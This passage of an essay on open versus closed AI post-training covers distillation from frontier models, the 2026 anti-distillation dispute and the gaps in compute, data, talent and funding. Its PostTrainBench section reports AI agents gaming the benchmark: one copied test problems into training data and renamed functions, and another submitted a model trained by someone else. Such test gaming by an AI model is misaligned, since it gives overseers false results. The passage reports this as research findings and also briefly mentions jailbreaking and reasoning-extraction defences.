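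Its main evidence was two models built on Meta's LLaMA. For Alpaca, Stanford researchers had an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions and answers, then finetuned the smallest LLaMA on them, spending less than $600 in total. For Vicuna, a team from several universities finetuned LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. The team had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 questions. Vicuna received 92% of ChatGPT's total score, and Google's own chatbot, Bard, received 93%.

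Later that month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested this kind of copying in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They finetuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. The results looked excellent at first, with human raters judging about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

The effect mostly disappeared on tests with right and wrong answers. The base model with 13 billion weights answered 20% of a set of factual questions correctly. After training on a broad mix of ChatGPT's conversations, it answered 15% correctly, compared with 31% for ChatGPT itself. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data did little. The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure but not its factual knowledge, and raters who didn't check the facts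 couldn't tell that it was missing. A GPT-4 judge can make the same mistake, so Vicuna's 92% was weak support for the memo.

Although imitating ChatGPT in general had failed, the Berkeley team found that imitating it on a narrow task worked. When they trained the same model on ChatGPT's answers to questions resembling those in the test, its score rose from 20% to 27%, closing more than half of its gap with ChatGPT.

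### Why copying reasoning works better

By 2025, small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions could beat one trained by reinforcement learning alone. Imitation had improved partly because the models were learning from written solutions instead of chat answers. A model that lacks the knowledge behind a chat answer can copy only how it sounds. A written solution shows the steps that led to its conclusion, including where the stronger model checked its work or abandoned a bad approach, and a smaller model can learn to carry out similar steps on new problems.

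Developers can also check the final answers in maths and programming and throw out wrong solutions, which is much harder with general chat. The base models were better too, so they already had more knowledge for the examples to draw out. All this fits the Berkeley result, since competition maths and programming are fairly narrow tasks.

According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic found that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while a model trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. This explains why closed labs now hide or summarize the reasoning their models write before answering.

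Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that none of this is distillation in the original technical sense. That method trains the student on information about the teacher, chiefly its probabilities for every possible next token. Companies don't expose this information through their paid services, which give customers only the text.

### The dispute over distillation in 2026

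In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, fewer than the 220,000 R1 solutions that Hugging Face gave away in 2025. In September, Anthropic wrote that overseas labs had used such methods extensively to keep pace with American ones, and it repeated the charge in October in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026).

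In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert accepts that some Chinese labs hack or jailbreak American services and says that stopping them is important. He objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it will stigmatize distillation, which academics and ordinary businesses depend on. Fully open recipes depend on it too, since Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both learned from other companies' models. LawAI notes that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

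Others want the government to act. A commentary in Just Security argues that companies' technical defences won't deter Chinese labs. A policy centre at Fudan University in Shanghai sees the American campaign against distillation as partly an effort to keep competition in line with American interests.

In October, Anthropic said new measures had cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. According to 许, new accounts can no longer edit the conversation history to draw out Claude's reasoning, and classifiers block attempts to have that reasoning translated or copied into the answer. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts and says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning these customers away. OpenAI published a post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, on 20 November.

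Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress comes from copying. Some commentators say that most of it depends on distillation from closed American models. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues instead that examples from frontier models give reasoning training a very good start but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that cutting off distillation completely would be a temporary setback, and that it would most hurt independent labs that lack the data companies like ByteDance and Xiaomi have. Lambert thinks the focus on distillation overlooks the training environments that Chinese labs buy or build.

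The best number available is Anthropic's programming result, which shows an 8.6-point advantage for full reasoning over summaries. Finding the total effect of copying Claude would also require the score of the same model trained without any Claude data.

In its announcement of GLM-5.3, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) called the model's hacking skills "emergent", meaning that they arose without being a direct target of training. Anthropic says the company distilled the hacking skills of leading American models. Outsiders can't check either account without the training data.

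The October defences may eventually test whether Chinese models stay close mainly by copying. If they do, their lag should grow once their developers run out of fresh reasoning from Claude. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three weeks after Anthropic's announcement with a shorter lag than Kimi K3, but Moonshot had probably gathered most of its training data before then. Developers can also turn to American models with weaker protection.

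## Computing power, data, know-how and money

If American labs succeed in hiding their models' reasoning, open teams will have to produce more of their own training material. To do that, they need chips, tasks to train the model on, people who know what to try, and money, and closed labs have more of all four.

### Computing power

At Cornell, Lambert showed a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computing power. In it, post-training's share rises from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in the last quarter of 2026, while pretraining's falls from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are estimates, but OpenAI's releases fit the trend. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so post-training alone drove 18 months of gains. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5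 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the shift to extra computing power achieving more in post-training than in pretraining.

Post-training has become expensive largely because the tasks have become long. Microsoft AI, which Lambert doesn't count among the frontier labs, timed a million rollouts from one day of a production run:

| Type of task | Median time | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 |
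| Maths and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

In each turn, the model takes a step, such as running a test, and reads the result. In a GRPO run that makes eight attempts at each problem, typical attempts take a total of 56 minutes for a maths problem and more than 12 hours for a software problem. The attempts run in parallel, but a team that waited for each batch to finish before updating the model could make at most about 200 updates a day on maths and 15 on software. Labs avoid the wait by generating new attempts while the model trains on slightly older ones, which requires more machines and much more complicated code.

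The model spends some of those 93 minutes waiting for ordinary programs to run, which doesn't occupy an AI chip. But long rollouts fill up memory, and a second language model often has to grade the result. Safety monitoring adds to the computing cost too. After an incident involving Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models' reasoning adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

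Universities have far less computing power than this. In 2024, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. Only about 10% had access to Nvidia's H100 chips, and two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower. The survey is small and two years old, but Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on 1,024 H100s, and few universities are likely to have acquired that many since.

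The best counterargument is that followers need less computing power than leaders. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for only a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest goes to experiments, and a team that already knows which experiments worked can skip many of the others. Moonshot has come within about three months of the frontier despite having far fewer chips than the American labs. Other organisations also have plenty of hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

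But open teams can't easily get the other half. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that even start-ups whose business is running open models struggle to find chips, because Anthropic and OpenAI are buying so many. Moonshot's success shows that a follower can economise, but Moonshot is well funded and keeps its recipe private, and a university still couldn't afford the remaining cost.

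Plenty of research remains affordable. The random-rewards experiments, Goodfire's work on harmful behaviour and Ai2's DR Tulu 2 all used small models. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) lists six questions he considers vastly underexplored. Two look feasible to study on a few chips: how training gives a model its character, and how to stop a reasoning model from thinking longer than it needs to. A third, how the results of reinforcement learning change with scale, is much harder on a small budget because it requires large runs.

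### Data

AI models can supply preference judgements for far less money than people can, although human preference data looked like a lasting advantage in 2023. For Llama 2, Meta collected more than 1.4 million human judgements of which of two answers was better. At the $5 to $20 per judgement that Lambert quoted in early 2025, 1.4 million would cost between $7 million and $28 million, while an AI model could supply the same number for less than $14,000.

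Cheap AI judgements were good enough for many purposes. Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google trained one model on human preferences and another on an AI model's, then asked people to compare the results. People preferred the AI-trained model's summaries to the SFT baseline's 71% of the time and the human-trained model's 73% of the time, a negligible difference. The AI-trained model's answers were harmless 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the human-trained model. GPT-4o likewise took the place of human raters for Tülu 3's preference pairs.

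AI judges tend to favour long answers and answers that resemble their own, and they can't discover what a group of people wants if nobody has asked those people. In work at Ai2 in 2024, Lester James Miranda and colleagues found that a well-chosen mixture of human and AI judgements trained better reward models than either kind alone. Human judgements helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or a moderate safety concern. So human data is still useful, but a team that can't afford it can get most of the benefit from AI judgements.

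Closed labs now have a bigger advantage in training environments. In an October essay on benchmarks, Lambert wrote that many recent gains come from environments that closely resemble the tests. Keeping up across several fields therefore requires a supply of new environments and the software to train on them. He suspects that some open-weight labs depend on buying data that takes a while to arrive.

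In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers to write tasks and grading criteria, said the next month that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. Two days of those payments would cover the $2.75 million training run behind the first Olmo 3 reasoning model. Lambert has been a paid adviser to Mercor since June 2026, as Interconnects discloses, so he has some interest in people thinking that this kind of data matters, but the spending suggests that the labs think so too.

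A lab that buys a set of environments has to keep adding harder tasks, because under GRPO a model learns nothing from a task it always solves.

Open collections could spread this work across many contributors. In August 2025, the start-up Prime Intellect opened its Environments Hub, where anyone can publish or download environments. That November it released INTELLECT-3, a model trained with reinforcement learning on tasks from the hub, along with the training code and the environments. INTELLECT-3 started from a Z.ai base model whose data is secret, so only its post-training was fully published.

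Closed labs can download public environments too, which limits how much a hub can narrow the gap. A hub still helps open teams more, because they start with less. Volunteers are also more likely to contribute programming puzzles than medical cases that need a cardiologist to grade. Lambert lists open environments among his six underexplored questions and asks how to create them with scalable methods.

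### Know-how

A paper on post-training mostly describes the run that worked. It gives the final data mixture and settings, and usually leaves out most of the rejected alternatives, the early signs that a run was going wrong and the weeks of software repairs. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. When a company publishes only the outcome, other teams have to repeat much of that exploration, as Hugging Face did when it tried to reproduce R1.

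Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, thinks the main bottleneck is a shortage of skilled people. Asked why nobody in America had spent a few billion dollars on a better open model than Kimi, he replied, "It's not money, it's talent, man." Lambert quotes the exchange and agrees completely. Patel said that most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the others are scattered across a hundred start-ups. He considers Moonshot's team about as skilled as those at the American labs. His best evidence is that several American companies have regularly fallen behind Chinese labs while spending more.

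Publishing a recipe doesn't transfer the judgement of the people who made it, which is a serious problem for open recipes. But that judgement may become less scarce if AI agents can do post-training work.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving an agent a small base model, one H100 chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular benchmark. The agent got no starter code and no human help. It could search the web, collect data and choose any method, but it was not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the grading or substitute another model. Four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations. At $2 per chip-hour, running all of them costs at most $560, plus the fees for the agent.

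In the original results, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the companies' own post-trained versions of the same four models. Agents sometimes beat the company's version on individual tasks. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Claude Opus 4.7 took first place on the leaderboard on 24 April 2026, and GPT-5.5 joined it five days later. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released much stronger models since, so 23.2% is almost certainly out of date as a measure of what agents can do.

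The comparison with the companies' versions is unfair to both sides. The companies usually used far more than ten hours on one chip, but they were building general assistants, while each agent was optimizing for a single benchmark.

All of the agents started with SFT and mostly stayed with it, putting their effort into cleaning data and adjusting settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried reinforcement learning on a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on only 3%. The agents used preference tuning only once. They were therefore already useful for the routine part of post-training, but showed little of the judgement about methods that Patel has in mind. They might show more with a larger compute budget, since having only ten hours on one chip discourages ambitious choices.

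Some agents cheated. Rank and colleagues flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's roughly 84 runs for contamination, mostly because it had copied test problems into the training data and renamed the functions. After its own attempts produced unusable results, Kimi K2.5 submitted a finished model that someone else had trained. Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no contamination. An open team that relied on such agents would still need people who can tell whether a higher score reflects real improvement or leaked test problems.

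If AI agents made know-how cheaper, small teams would benefit on the steps that agents can do. This wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap with closed labs, which have the best agents first and more chips to run the experiments those agents propose. Computing power matters even more if anyone can rent an agent that is competent at post-training research.

### Money

Meta was once the most generous large funder of openness. Its 2024 paper on Llama 3 described six rounds of post-training in unusual detail, although Meta did not release the data. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) still lists Mark Zuckerberg's July 2024 essay as one of the clearest explanations of why a company would release its models. A year after that essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Meta then kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private.

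In October 2026 Meta partly reversed course with Muse Spark Open. Lambert welcomed it on Interconnects, writing "US open weights are back!" According to his Harvard lecture, the licence sets the same $20 million threshold as Kimi K3's for companies that sell access to the model, and users must follow Meta's acceptable-use policy. Meta has changed its policy twice in about two years, so an open team that depends on Meta's next base model can't plan ahead.

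Nvidia has a steadier motive, because it profits when many companies run AI on its chips and loses if a few giant customers dominate the market and design their own chips. Lambert thinks Nvidia's partly open Nemotron project has strong people and the right ambition but hasn't succeeded yet.

In November, Nvidia announced that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned with immediate effect. Lambert saw open models as one of Huang's personal bets and thinks Nvidia's funding for them will "very likely dry up". Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super on 1 December, but it must have been in preparation long before Huang resigned, so the next budget will be a better test of whether the funding will continue.

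The largest grant for fully open work also depends on Nvidia. In 2025, Ai2 received $152 million to build open AI infrastructure for science, with $77 million from Nvidia and $75 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency. A good part of this support has already gone into a cluster of Nvidia B300 chips, which began operating in May 2026. Ai2 works with four universities on the programme, which has to cover language, multimodal and scientific models.

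In August 2025 Lambert launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), which called for an American open-model lab with at least 10,000 leading-edge chips. Renting 10,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $175 million a year, more than the whole Ai2 grant.

The US government has given open models more encouragement than money. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and better access to computing power for academics. The NSF's $75 million is the most concrete help so far, but it wasn't a response to ATOM, since the NSF announced the award within days of the project's launch. By June 2026, President Trump had signed an order on reviewing AI models and Congress was discussing further legislation. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) feared that new rules might restrict open models, even by accident.

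The sums differ widely. The second row assumes that Ai2's 82% applies to Olmo 3, and the last row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Training run for the first Olmo 3 reasoning model | $2.75 million |
| The same, with exploratory work | about $15 million |
| NSF and Nvidia funding for Ai2 | $152 million |
| 10,000 chips for a year | about $175 million |
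| OpenAI's planned spending on computing in 2026 | about $50 billion |

The Ai2 grant would pay for the computing behind about ten projects the size of Olmo 3, not counting salaries. OpenAI spends as much as the whole grant in about 27 hours, though its budget also covers serving customers. By this measure, a government or a large foundation could easily afford a fully open recipe like those of 2025, but it could not match a closed lab's spending.

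Lambert's new organisation, Trillium Labs, launched on 2 October 2026 to build what Interconnects calls "the open science of frontier AI", with a focus on post-training. His six questions are probably the best guide to what it will study. The goal suits the smaller sums because none of the questions requires Trillium to release the world's best model. However, some require experiments large enough for researchers to learn something about frontier models, and these will be expensive when rollouts last an hour and a half.
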